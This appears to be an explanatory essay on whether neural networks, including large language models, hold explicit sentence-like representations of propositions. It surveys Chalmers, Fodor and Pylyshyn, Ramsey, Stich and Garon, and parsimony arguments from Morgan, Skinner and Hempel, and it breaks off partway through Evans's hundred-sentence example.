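# Do neural networks contain explicit, sentence-like representations?

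## What it means for a network to represent a proposition explicitly

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of calculations. Each calculation produces a list of numbers that the next one uses. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether any of these lists work like sentences. Sentences are made of parts that recur in other sentences. A declarative sentence also expresses a proposition, which is something true or false that a reader can draw conclusions from. A network might hold states with these properties between its input and its output, in a notation that no programmer designed, or it might turn sentences into other sentences without any sentence-like states in between.

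The sentences "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" contain the same words, but one can be true while the other is false. A network that correctly answers "Who needed help?" after either sentence must distinguish them, but we can infer little from its answers about how it does so. It could have one state for the spy, one for the poet and some way of marking who did the helping. Or it could use an atomic code, in which each whole sentence has a single unanalysable pattern with no parts that could be reused in another sentence.

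### Layers, weights and activation vectors

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the outputs, and the weights normally stay fixed afterward. A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it computes for a given input.

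Activation vectors therefore change with every input, while weights stay the same. If a network with fixed weights has just received the sentence about the spy, only its activations can reflect that. A fact it learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can be stored in the weights while the network processes something else.

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer then computes an update for each position in the text and adds it to the vector already there:

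new vector = old vector + update.

Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, usually earlier ones in a language model. The rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately. Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. Once the model has processed "poet" at the end of the example sentence, the vector at that position may also carry information about the spy and the helping.

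In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) estimates that these vectors contain over 10,000 numbers per token in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Engineers don't assign meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers have to use experiments to find out what information a vector carries. They mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activation vectors. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. An intervention changes activation vectors during a run to test whether the output changes as predicted.

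### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Finding that a network has a state for *spy* and a state for *poet* is a long way from finding a proposition. Chalmers makes the point with a grimmer pair. Suppose the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. It could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and a list of active concepts would not show which. (Both are commands, but the trouble is the same for statements: "The robot killed the guard" and "The guard killed the robot" activate the same concepts.)

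One can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that the spy helped the poet, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes. Chalmers also lists intention, hope, fear and credence, which is belief by degrees. A credence of 0.25 in rain means taking the chance of rain to be one in four. The difference between attitudes matters in practice because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Supposing is the easiest attitude to confuse with believing. A model told to "Suppose the spy helped the poet" should draw conclusions from the supposition but not report it afterwards as a fact.

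Attitudes can also be active or stored. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and philosophers call that belief dispositional. A judgment someone is making now is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a network's occurrent states would be in its activations and its dispositional states in its weights. The two kinds of state require different evidence, and a result about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

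Chalmers uses a broad notion, the generalised propositional attitude, which avoids the objection that a program has no mind and so believes nothing, because these attitudes don't require a mind. A thermostat has simple attitudes of this kind because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Map-like states in a mouse's brain also count, since a map can be right or wrong about where things are. This is a sensible way to set aside a dispute that experiments on networks cannot settle, but it also lets very simple systems have attitudes. The thermostat's reading is true or false of the room, yet it has no subject, no predicate and no part that could recur in another thought. Chalmers says that interpreting a system in terms of its attitudes does not require a "language of thought". Agreeing that a network has beliefs in this broad sense therefore leaves open whether any of its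 states resemble sentences.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from implicit representations in *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay of the early 1980s. As Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, an explicit representation is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. An implicit representation is whatever the explicit ones logically imply. A system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up.

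Dennett's tacit representations are know-how built into a device, and his example is a pocket calculator. It displays 4 when someone types 2 + 2 because its engineers arranged the circuits to behave in accordance with arithmetic. It contains no rule stating that 2 + 2 = 4. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that works from a table of stored sums, whose entries would be explicit representations. The two calculators could give the same answer to every sum in the table, so a user who saw only those answers could not tell them apart.

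Spitzer counts network architectures among the things that can carry tacit representations, which seems a natural description of knowledge in the weights. But other things inside a network could still be explicit. Dennett accepted that a calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and "a variety of interim results". A calculator working out (2 + 2) × 3 may store a 4 before it reaches 12, although its rules of addition are not written anywhere inside it. The dispute about networks is largely about whether they have interim results that are propositions. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who championed the view that thinking manipulates symbols, accepted that some rules must be hardwired. A system that needed a further explicit rule before it could apply any rule would never get started.

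A fact must be more than computable from a state to count as explicit in it, or the question becomes trivial. Someone who has written down 17 and 19 has not written down 323, even though it is their product. Likewise, a language model works out its conclusions about a passage from the passage and its weights, so given those weights, the vectors at the first layer already determine every conclusion it will reach. If computability were enough, the network would explicitly represent all its conclusions before computing them. It would also represent far too many propositions. Chalmers notes that a system that believes *p* arguably believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, at least dispositionally, and no finite system has a separate state for each of those.

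*When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, by the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1990), treats access as central to explicitness. According to Steiner, Kirsh proposed that people base their idea of explicitness on written words, which have a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, mean something determinate and are immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all of these properties. He instead required that a symbol be easy to separate from its neighbours, trivial to identify and readable in constant time, which means within a fixed number of steps. These processing conditions apply naturally to a network because each layer performs a fixed round of arithmetic. Information that the next layer can use directly is more explicit than information that would take twenty more layers to extract.

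Steiner objects that ease of access concerns what a system can do, not what is present in it. His best case is stored knowledge. Some philosophers who tied explicitness to ease of access, including Andy Clark, were willing to call a piece of knowledge explicit if the system could readily recover it from its connection weights, even while the system was doing something else. But knowledge can be accessible at a given moment without being accessed at that moment, and a theory that calls it explicit in both cases loses the distinction between active and stored states. Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence, at the time in question, has the function of carrying the content. Two distinct patterns may share many units as long as they are not the same throughout. Weights that store many facts on top of one another fail the test, although they affect what the system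 does. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes an intermediate position, keeping a structural requirement while treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

Steiner's definition is close to what researchers need, but it is too weak for sentence-like representations because he deliberately requires no internal structure. An atomic code for "The spy helped the poet" would satisfy it. To count as sentence-like, an explicit representation must be a distinct internal state that carries a proposition, consists of reusable parts, and affects later steps by virtue of having those parts. Kirsh uses the term more loosely, giving more weight to quick access than to composition.

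### Four requirements

Experiments can test the parts of this definition separately. The most basic requirement is that an investigator can tell from the activation vectors alone that the spy helped the poet. This corresponds to what Chalmers calls the information principle, on which a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under this principle, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. Probes test whether the content can be recovered from the vectors. Success with a probe is necessary but proves rather little, because correlations are easy to find in a vector of 10,000 numbers and an elaborate probe may compute the content itself.

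Recovering the words is not enough either, because the parts must be bound to their positions. Suppose that a network stored the sentence by adding up one vector for each word. Addition ignores order, so

*spy* + *helped* + *poet* = *poet* + *helped* + *spy*,

and the two example sentences would become the same state. To prevent this, the network has to tie each filler (spy, poet) to its role (the one who helps, the one who receives help). There are several mathematical ways to do so, one of which, the tensor product, multiplies each filler vector by a vector for its role before adding. An atomic code also keeps the sentences apart, but it gives a probe nothing to carry over. A probe for the helper that has learned from sentences about spies and poets should therefore also work on a pairing of familiar words that it has never met, and investigators can check whether it does.

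The state must also affect later processing, since a vector can carry information that no later layer uses. Chalmers's use principle, on which a state represents what it drives further processing and behaviour towards, captures this requirement, and interventions can test whether it is met. If an investigator swaps the spy and the poet in the vectors and changes nothing else, the model should now answer that the poet did the helping. It should also change its answers to other questions that depend on the same fact, such as who owes whom a favour. If the swap changes only one stock phrase, that would suggest the investigator has found a cue for that phrase.

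Finally, something in the network has to mark the attitude taken towards the proposition. If the vectors for "The spy helped the poet" look the same and have the same effects whether the sentence is asserted, supposed, denied or wished for, the network has encoded the proposition but no attitude towards it. Investigators must also separate what the text asserts from what the model treats as true, since a model can track the events in a story without treating them as fact.

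A network can meet some of these requirements and fail others. It can also meet all of them for sentences it was given but none for sentences of its own. Encoding "The spy helped the poet" after receiving those words is easier than forming a new proposition, since the parts arrive separately and in order. If the passage also contains "Whoever helps the poet gets a medal" and "Everyone with a medal dines at the palace", and the model correctly answers where the spy dines, it may have formed the proposition that the spy gets a medal, which appears in neither the text nor the answer. That proposition would be an interim result in Dennett's sense, and the clearest case of what defenders of inner sentences have in mind. But the model might also have linked helping the poet to the palace without any state that represents who has a medal.

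### Two languages of thought

The idea that thinking takes place in an inner language goes back at least to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century. Chalmers (2023), in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, separates two claims that are often combined under the name "language of thought". The representational language of thought is the claim that thought uses representations structured like sentences. At a minimum, representations of things (*Biden*) and of properties (*president*) combine into a whole with a truth value (*Biden is president*) and can be reused in other wholes (*Biden is from Delaware*). The computational language of thought, which Chalmers credits to Fodor's 1975 book, adds that the symbols in those representations are also the units that computation operates on.

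In an ordinary computer program, a symbol both stands for something and is a unit of computation. A program about spies might contain the symbol SPY, which it copies, compares and moves as a whole, without regard to its internal structure. Any other string of letters would work as well. In most neural networks, nothing does both jobs. A concept is spread over many units, and the arithmetic applies to individual units, which have no meaning on their own. Chalmers calls this subsymbolic computation. It rules out the computational language of thought, which requires symbols that do both jobs, but is compatible with the representational one. He thinks it arguable that large language models combine structured representations of facts with subsymbolic computation.

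The four requirements therefore concern the representational claim. The requirement that later steps use a state and its parts is weaker than the computational claim, though the two may look alike. It requires only that exchanging the helper change the conclusions in the right way, and arithmetic on thousands of individual numbers could do that.

Chalmers denies that a network with structured representations merely implements a symbolic system, as a chip implements a program, though defenders of symbols often say it does. An implementation, in the standard sense, is a finer-grained version of the same algorithm with the same inputs and outputs, and he holds that the most interesting networks never implement a symbolic algorithm in this sense. Combining and separating symbols is only a small part of what a network can do with its vectors, and he attributes much of its ability to the other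 operations. He argues from the general success of deep learning, not from an examination of what any particular network computes, so his argument doesn't rule out that some network, or part of one, runs a symbolic procedure.

Three views have emerged on whether networks contain sentence-like representations. The first is that networks implement symbols. On this view, training builds a symbol-manipulating system out of units and weights, and the network's arithmetic runs that system. The second, more moderate view is that networks approximate symbolic structure. A description in terms of fillers and roles then captures much of what their vectors do, but the underlying computation is finer-grained and sometimes departs from that description. The third is that sentence-like states are unnecessary, because a network can behave as if it held and combined propositions without containing any distinct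 state that expresses one.

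## Arguments from the nature of thought and of distributed storage

Philosophers worked out the main arguments for and against inner sentences in neural networks around 1990, when a typical network had a few dozen units and people called the field connectionism. The case for inner sentences starts from a fact about thought, and the case against them starts from how a network stores what it has learned.

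### Systematicity

Someone who can think that the spy helped the poet can also think that the poet helped the spy. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, call this systematicity. The ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others made of the same parts. They contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Because each line of a phrase book can be learned on its own, a tourist could memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which no native speaker would find difficult. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animal thought to be systematic too, though they admit this is an empirical bet. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the reverse.

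Inference shows the same pattern. Nobody who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" fails to infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store."

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain all this by what they call Classical architecture, which has two defining features. Complex representations literally contain simpler ones, whose meanings fix the meaning of the whole, and the processes that operate on representations depend on their form. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. This rule applies to "A&B" and to much longer expressions of the same form. In a simple network, by contrast, a unit labelled "A&B" might excite a unit labelled "A". The unit itself has no parts, and the network would run the same way with different labels. A designer could omit the link from "C&D" to "C" without affecting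 the rest of the network.

Splitting the proposition into role-specific units doesn't help. Suppose a network represents that the spy helped the poet by using one unit for *spy-as-helper* and another for *poet-as-helped*. The *spy-as-helper* unit has no more in common with a *spy-as-helped* unit than with any other, so nothing about the network gives us reason to expect that it could also represent that the poet helped the spy.

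Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a network cannot explain systematicity if its representations have no constituents. If the representations do have constituents, and the network's processes respond to them, then in their view the network only implements a symbol system, and the theory of thought is still the theory of that symbol system.

### How far the argument reaches

The premise is about minds and need not hold for a trained network. Tests would have to show whether a given network can handle the poet helping the spy, and they may show that it usually can, or that it can only with common words. Without such tests, we don't know whether the network has any systematicity to explain.

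Fodor and Pylyshyn also insist that a theorist must explain why all networks come with both thoughts, not just stipulate that they do. This is a fair demand, but training could provide the explanation. A network that must handle many sentences with few units may learn to reuse parts, because a new pattern for each sentence would take up too much of its limited capacity. This is a guess, and it needs checking in each case.

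Constituents alone don't explain systematicity on the Classical view either. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation, systematicity follows from the assumption that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, together with a rule that lets any noun phrase stand on either side of "loves". A symbol system whose rule allowed "John" only as a subject would still have constituents, but it couldn't represent the girl loving John. The remaining difference is that a symbol system needs an odd rule to produce such a gap, whereas a network of atomic units has gaps unless something prevents them. This makes constituents a good explanation of systematicity, but not necessarily the only possible one.

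The most doubtful step is the last one, from unstructured units to networks in general. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn prove too much. Let *C* be the set of all possible networks with meanings assigned to their states, *L* the networks that give each concept its own unit, and *IMP* the networks that implement symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that the networks without compositional meaning are exactly

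*C* − *IMP*,

which is every network except the implementations. They work through an example from *L* and then say that nothing changes if each concept is a pattern over many units. But single units and patterns between them cover all of *C*. If the reasoning were sound, no network could have compositional meaning, including one that implemented an ordinary computer, and both sides agree that such networks are possible. Chalmers concludes that the argument succeeds at most for *L*, and that the true boundary lies somewhere between *L* and *C* − *IMP*.

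He blames the assumption that concepts are anchored. If the same unit always represents *spy*, a network can only combine concepts by switching on several units together, so it represents the two spy sentences identically. If a concept is instead a pattern over many units, that pattern can change with the word's position. In a network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce quite different states because each word's contribution depends on its position.

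Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that implementations were never their target. They define a connectionist theory as one that assigns meanings to nodes and recognises only causal links among them, so their argument does not cover a network that runs a symbol system. This definition repairs the logic, but it also excludes networks whose vectors have internal structure, whether or not they implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought in 1988 that there were no serious proposals for such networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that researchers had already made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so the presence of structure could not be what divided the two sides.

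### Structure without parts side by side

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the parts of a representation are physically present whenever the whole is, as the word "spy" is in a written sentence that uses it. He argued that a system can have compositional representations without this property, as long as general and reliable procedures build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. He called this functional compositionality.

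Gödel numbering, a device from logic, shows how this can work. Let *spy* be 1, *helped* 2 and *poet* 3, and use these numbers as powers of the first three primes. "The spy helped the poet" becomes

2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250,

and "The poet helped the spy" becomes

2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360.

Factorising 2,250 recovers all three words in order, even though no digit of the number stands for the spy. The same procedure works for every other sentence in the code.

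Defenders of symbols accepted that the parts of a distributed representation might be recoverable but denied that such parts could have any effect. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued against Paul Smolensky's tensor products on the grounds that a part cannot cause anything unless it is physically present. They concluded that a network would have to extract the parts first, and would then be processing symbols in the ordinary way.

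An experiment Chalmers ran in 1990 bears directly on this objection. He used Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns to compress several vectors into one and then recover the originals. By applying the compression repeatedly, the network can encode a whole sentence, including its grammatical structure, in a vector of fixed size. Chalmers encoded active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive counterparts, then trained a separate network to turn the vector of each active sentence into the vector of its passive form. This second network never received the separate words, but it learned the transformation and applied it correctly to sentences outside its training set.

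*Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* shows a limit to this result. The transforming network generalised perfectly when the compressing network had trained on every sentence in the collection. When the compressing network had trained on only a random sample, it often failed to encode and decode the remaining sentences. The follow-up study traces this weakness to the codes for individual words and reports 100% generalisation with better ones. The design can therefore work, but some of its success is due to the people who chose the codes.

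Robert Hadley raised a further objection in 1994. He examined six networks of this period, including Chalmers's, and found that none clearly showed what he called strong systematicity, the ability to handle a word in a grammatical position where it had never occurred in training. In most cases the training sentences had probably contained every word in every position. A network trained on "spy" as both subject and object has a much easier task than one trained on it only as a subject, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument makes the second case the interesting one.

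Even so, the experiment counters the claim that the parts of a representation must exist separately before a system can respond to them. A symbolic program that converts a sentence to the passive would extract the subject, verb and object, then reorder them. Chalmers did not build these steps into his network. Training might have produced something equivalent inside it, and correct outputs alone cannot rule this out, but a sceptic who thinks so would have to find it.

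### Beliefs that share their weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue from distributed storage that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. These networks spread information widely over their weights and have no units that anyone could naturally read as symbols. The modeller must also intend them as an account of cognition itself, not of the machinery beneath it.

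Their reason is that common sense takes beliefs to be discrete, to have meanings and to be able to act as causes separately from one another, a combination they call propositional modularity. Henry, for example, can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. In their example of separate causes, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used.

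To show what a memory without this property would be like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. Its weights and the constants added at each hidden and output unit made 73 adjustable numbers in total. Eight inputs coded the animal and eight the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

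Network B learned the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added belief, whereas a traditional model of memory would have a separate entry for it. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer, because each weight helps to store many facts and each fact depends on many weights. They add that networks that "believe" dogs have fur share no feature that can be described in terms of units and weights, so a theory framed in those terms could not treat everyone who believes it as a natural group, as psychology does.

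The published codes show that the demonstration is weaker than it looks. Dogs and cats have the same attributes, and fish have the others. Every mammal attribute has at least four 1s in its code, and every fish attribute has at most three, including the eggs added for Network B. The third and fourth digits of the animal's code are 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. All 17 answers therefore follow from the rule that a sentence is true if it pairs a fish with an attribute whose code has at most three 1s, or a mammal with one whose code has at least four. This rule also gives the right answers for cats' legs and cats' scales. The network may not have learned exactly this rule, but it did not need to store 16 separate facts to do the task. If it stored one generalisation, the absence of 16 separate beliefs would be little evidence about how networks store facts that no rule connects.

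The inputs also have the structure that the example is meant to show is absent. "Dogs" has the same code in every sentence about dogs, and that code is placed next to the code for the attribute, like adjacent words in a sentence. The network can generalise because the experimenters gave it sentences with reusable parts.

### Replies to the argument from storage

Ramsey and colleagues considered several replies. One is that the network might store its propositions discretely in a way nobody has yet noticed, as a word processor can scatter a sentence over distant memory addresses and still delete it on its own. They conceded that this was possible and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they said it was up to their critics to find it.

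Another reply is that the belief is the pattern of activation on the hidden units. Each sentence had its own pattern, and the values for "Dogs have fur" were 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A network also can't hold thousands of activation patterns at once. They argue that the belief can't be the network's disposition to produce the pattern either, because the dispositions for different sentences all depend on the same weights and so, unlike Clouseau's two beliefs, can't act separately.

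These answers concern stored beliefs. They do not settle whether a network forms explicit propositions during a run, because those would be the kind of pattern that Ramsey and colleagues excluded as too short-lived. A network could store its knowledge in shared weights and still produce well-structured propositions from it, one at a time.

In a 1994 reply, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the argument about causes. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, everything else encoded in them must be too. Forster and Saidel offered a concrete network as a counterexample and concluded that belief psychology and connectionism complement each other. In his 1993 dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism*, Saidel had similarly held that connectionists and defenders of belief were both right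 in some ways.

Network A's codes illustrate why the assumption is doubtful. A connection passes on its weight multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from, so it passes on nothing when that unit's activity is zero. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the 16 inputs, which leaves half of the 64 first-layer weights idle. "Fish have scales" switches on six inputs, only two of which are also on for "Dogs have fur". The two sentences therefore share just eight active first-layer weights, so a network can store facts in the same set of weights without using all of them each time. This does not fully reproduce the case of Clouseau's two beliefs, however, because that case requires one stored fact rather than another to contribute to a conclusion about something else, and Network A draws no such conclusions.

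Other critics deny that everyday talk of beliefs implies any particular architecture of the mind. Radu Bogdan argues that such talk is a social practice for sharing information about one another. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan compares the argument to a case in physics. Quantum theory does not vindicate our everyday picture of middle-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs. This kind of reply may well defend the existence of beliefs, but it gives up the demand that each belief have a distinct internal state. A network that had beliefs only in this way would not represent them explicitly.

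### Sentence-like representations in other kinds of computation

Both disputes from around 1990 rested on the assumption that a system with structured representations must be a symbol system underneath. Chalmers rejected it again in 2023 by distinguishing the representational from the computational language of thought, and he named several ways to have one without the other. In structured connectionist networks such as his own, patterns for *Biden* and *president* combine into a pattern for the whole proposition. In vector symbolic architectures, researchers design the operations that bind and separate vectors. Steven Piantadosi has proposed a system whose basic units of computation are abstract operators that have no meanings until they combine.

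He bases his denial that such networks merely implement symbols on the passive sentences, which his network produced by operating on a whole vector at once. That example counts against the claim that structure always involves a symbol system.

Chalmers was replying to Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, who had argued in *The Best Game in Town* that evidence from across cognitive science supports a language of thought. They characterise it by six properties:

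- Discrete constituents: the parts of a representation are separate elements of it.
- Role-filler independence: *spy* stays the same representation whether the spy helps or receives help.
- Predicate–argument structure: *helped* applies to the spy and the poet, in that order.
- Logical operators: there are elements for *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*.
- Inferential promiscuity: the representation is available for many different inferences.
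- Abstract conceptual content: *spy* covers spies in general, however they look or sound.

The list is useful because a researcher can test for each property separately. Chalmers points out that almost none of the properties concern computation. Even discrete constituents, which sound like symbols, don't require symbolic processing. A language model that begins with one vector for each word of "Biden is president" has discrete constituents, but its computation is subsymbolic. In a network that blends *Biden* and *president* into one pattern, the constituents arguably aren't discrete, but the network may still represent the proposition. The list also omits attitudes such as believing or supposing.

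In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini counts any language of thought that a system processes by computation as computational, and calls it Classical if its representations and operations are digital, like strings of symbols in a computer. Chalmers would call fewer views computational. Piccinini argues that evidence about neurons rules out the Classical version for brains and best supports a Nonclassical one. On this view, some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, but they encode information nondigitally, and the computations that use them depend on much more than syntax.

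His conclusion doesn't transfer directly to artificial networks, which run on digital chips, but his claim that there is a level between the algorithm and the hardware does. This level, the architecture, determines what kinds of representation a system can process. Neuroscientists have to infer a brain's architecture, whereas engineers know a language model's architecture exactly because they designed it. Its basic operations are sums and products of vectors. But knowing the architecture doesn't tell engineers which algorithm training has built out of those operations.

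A single network may not have a single answer either. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a language model probably contains several kinds of representation, and that one should keep those in its weights apart from those in its activations. Some are mere labels, such as the arbitrary numbers that some systems assign to tokens. Others have a structure that mirrors the things they stand for. Mallory now describes this mirroring as a homomorphism, a mapping *f* from vectors to things such that

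*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *R′*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)),

where *R* is a relation between vectors and *R′* a relation between the things. If cities that are near each other have vectors that are near each other, the vectors form a kind of map. He had previously required each vector to stand for a different thing, but he dropped that condition after Corey Maley objected that a good system of representation can contain duplicates.

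What Mallory calls structural representation requires both mirroring and something in the network that uses the relation between the vectors. In a transformer, attention uses this relation because it multiplies pairs of vectors together and so responds to how they are related. He finds no such operation in the older recurrent networks, which compress a text into one running state. On this view, the same model could have map-like states for geography and sentence-like states for who helped whom, so finding the map-like states would not be evidence against the sentence-like ones.

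Theory combined with a behavioural test can still exclude an atomic code acquired sentence by sentence. With 100 nouns and 50 verbs, there are 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 possible sentences of the type "The spy helped the poet". Suppose that a network trains on 5,000 of them and then answers questions correctly about nearly all the others, including sentences with nouns in positions where they had not appeared during training. An atomic code gives no reason to expect this, since learning one sentence would not help the network with the next, so the parts of the sentence must make a difference somewhere. But the network might keep the parts side by side, as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, or blend them into one vector from which they can be recovered, as van Gelder proposed, or use them to produce the answer without ever forming a state for the whole proposition. Distinguishing these possibilities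 requires looking inside the network, which is also where any covert code of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would have to be found.

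## What parsimony says about representations that behaviour does not require

Before searching a network for covert codes, one can ask why anyone should expect to find them. Once training has fixed the weights, the output depends only on the input:

output = *f*(input, weights).

With enough computing time, an engineer could work through a network's arithmetic and calculate the probability it gives to every possible next word, without mentioning propositions or what they are about. Ockham's razor is the principle that theorists should not assume more kinds of thing than their explanations need. If *f*, the function the network computes, already predicts all its outputs, inner sentences seem to add nothing to the explanation.

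In this simple form, the argument would also rule out representations that we know exist. An engineer who knew every voltage in a laptop could predict what its screen will show next without mentioning the open spreadsheet, yet the laptop does store a number for each cell. Psychologists and philosophers of science have developed more careful versions of the argument, mostly for cases in which they could not look inside the system they were studying.

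### Dogs, pigeons and phosphorus

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His terrier Tony could open a garden gate by putting its head under the latch and lifting. Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by chance and improve slowly, but a visitor who saw only the result might have thought it understood latches. Morgan defended his canon on the evolutionary ground that higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so an animal can have the lower without the higher. He did not defend it as a preference for simple explanations, since the simplest account of a clever dog may be that it thinks as we do.

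This ranking is hard to apply to networks. An atomic code for each sentence is cruder than a stock of reusable parts, but it needs far more patterns, and there is no agreed scale for deciding which is "lower". Morgan's method is more useful. He judged what the dog Tony understood by how it had learned its trick, which the finished trick did not reveal.

Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, objected to inner causes more generally, whether neural, mental or merely conceptual. He argued that if we explain an animal's behaviour by saying that it expects food, we must then explain the expectation, which is probably harder. He preferred to measure how often an animal responds and find which conditions change that rate. He thought that with a good measure of this kind, psychologists would feel little need for hidden quantities such as the strength of a bond.

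Skinner did not deny that inner events occur, but he objected that theories about them give psychologists a false sense of having explained something. This is a fair warning to anyone who says that a model answered "the palace" because it represented that the spy gets a medal, since they still have to explain how that representation arose and how later layers used it. They can try to do so in a network because they can record the vectors at every layer. The warning is therefore a reason to examine the intermediate steps rather than ignore them.

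The philosopher Carl Hempel asked the same question about science in general. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better rule uses specific gravity, defined as

*s* = weight / volume,

and states that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats *s* as a hypothetical quantity for the sake of illustration. But having used it to find the better rule, we could replace it with weight divided by volume wherever it occurs.

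Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes the dilemma that Hempel built on such cases. Theoretical terms are meant to connect observations with other observations. If they fail to do this, they are unnecessary. If they succeed, a law could connect the observations directly, so the terms are still unnecessary.

A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 seems to strengthen the dilemma. Suppose that a formal theory uses both observational and theoretical words, and that a machine could list everything that follows from it. Craig showed how to construct a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. The machine lists those consequences as *O*₁, *O*₂, *O*₃ and so on. The new axioms are then

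*O*₁,  *O*₂ & *O*₂,  *O*₃ & *O*₃ & *O*₃, …

The repetitions make it possible to check whether a sentence is an axiom. One counts them, runs the machine that far down the list and compares the repeated sentence with the entry there. The new theory contains no theoretical words, but it usually has infinitely many axioms, and writing them down requires the old theory.

Hempel's main reply is that theories also support inferences that are only probable. His example is white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire in air at about 30°C. A chemist who observes the first three properties in a sample infers that it is probably white phosphorus, and predicts that it will ignite when warmed. That prediction does not follow by deduction, because other substances might share those three properties. If the theory states only what white phosphorus is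 like, all its statements would be true in a world that contained none. It therefore has no observational consequences beyond truths of logic, so Craig's method preserves nothing useful and loses the chemist's prediction. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela later defended versions of Hempel's argument. Its opponents included Herbert Bohnert and Wolfgang Stegmüller.

A hypothesis about a network's inner states can be useful in the same way. Running *f* gives the answer to one input at a time, but a researcher who has reason to think that a vector encodes that the spy helps the poet can predict the answers to many related questions, and what will happen if someone alters the vector. Because those predictions can fail, the hypothesis is more than a redescription of the outputs.

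### Evans's hundred sentences

A small example in Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) shows how two theories can predict all the same behaviour but describe different mechanisms. Wright (1986) sets it out and criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. The example is a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* …) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* …). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

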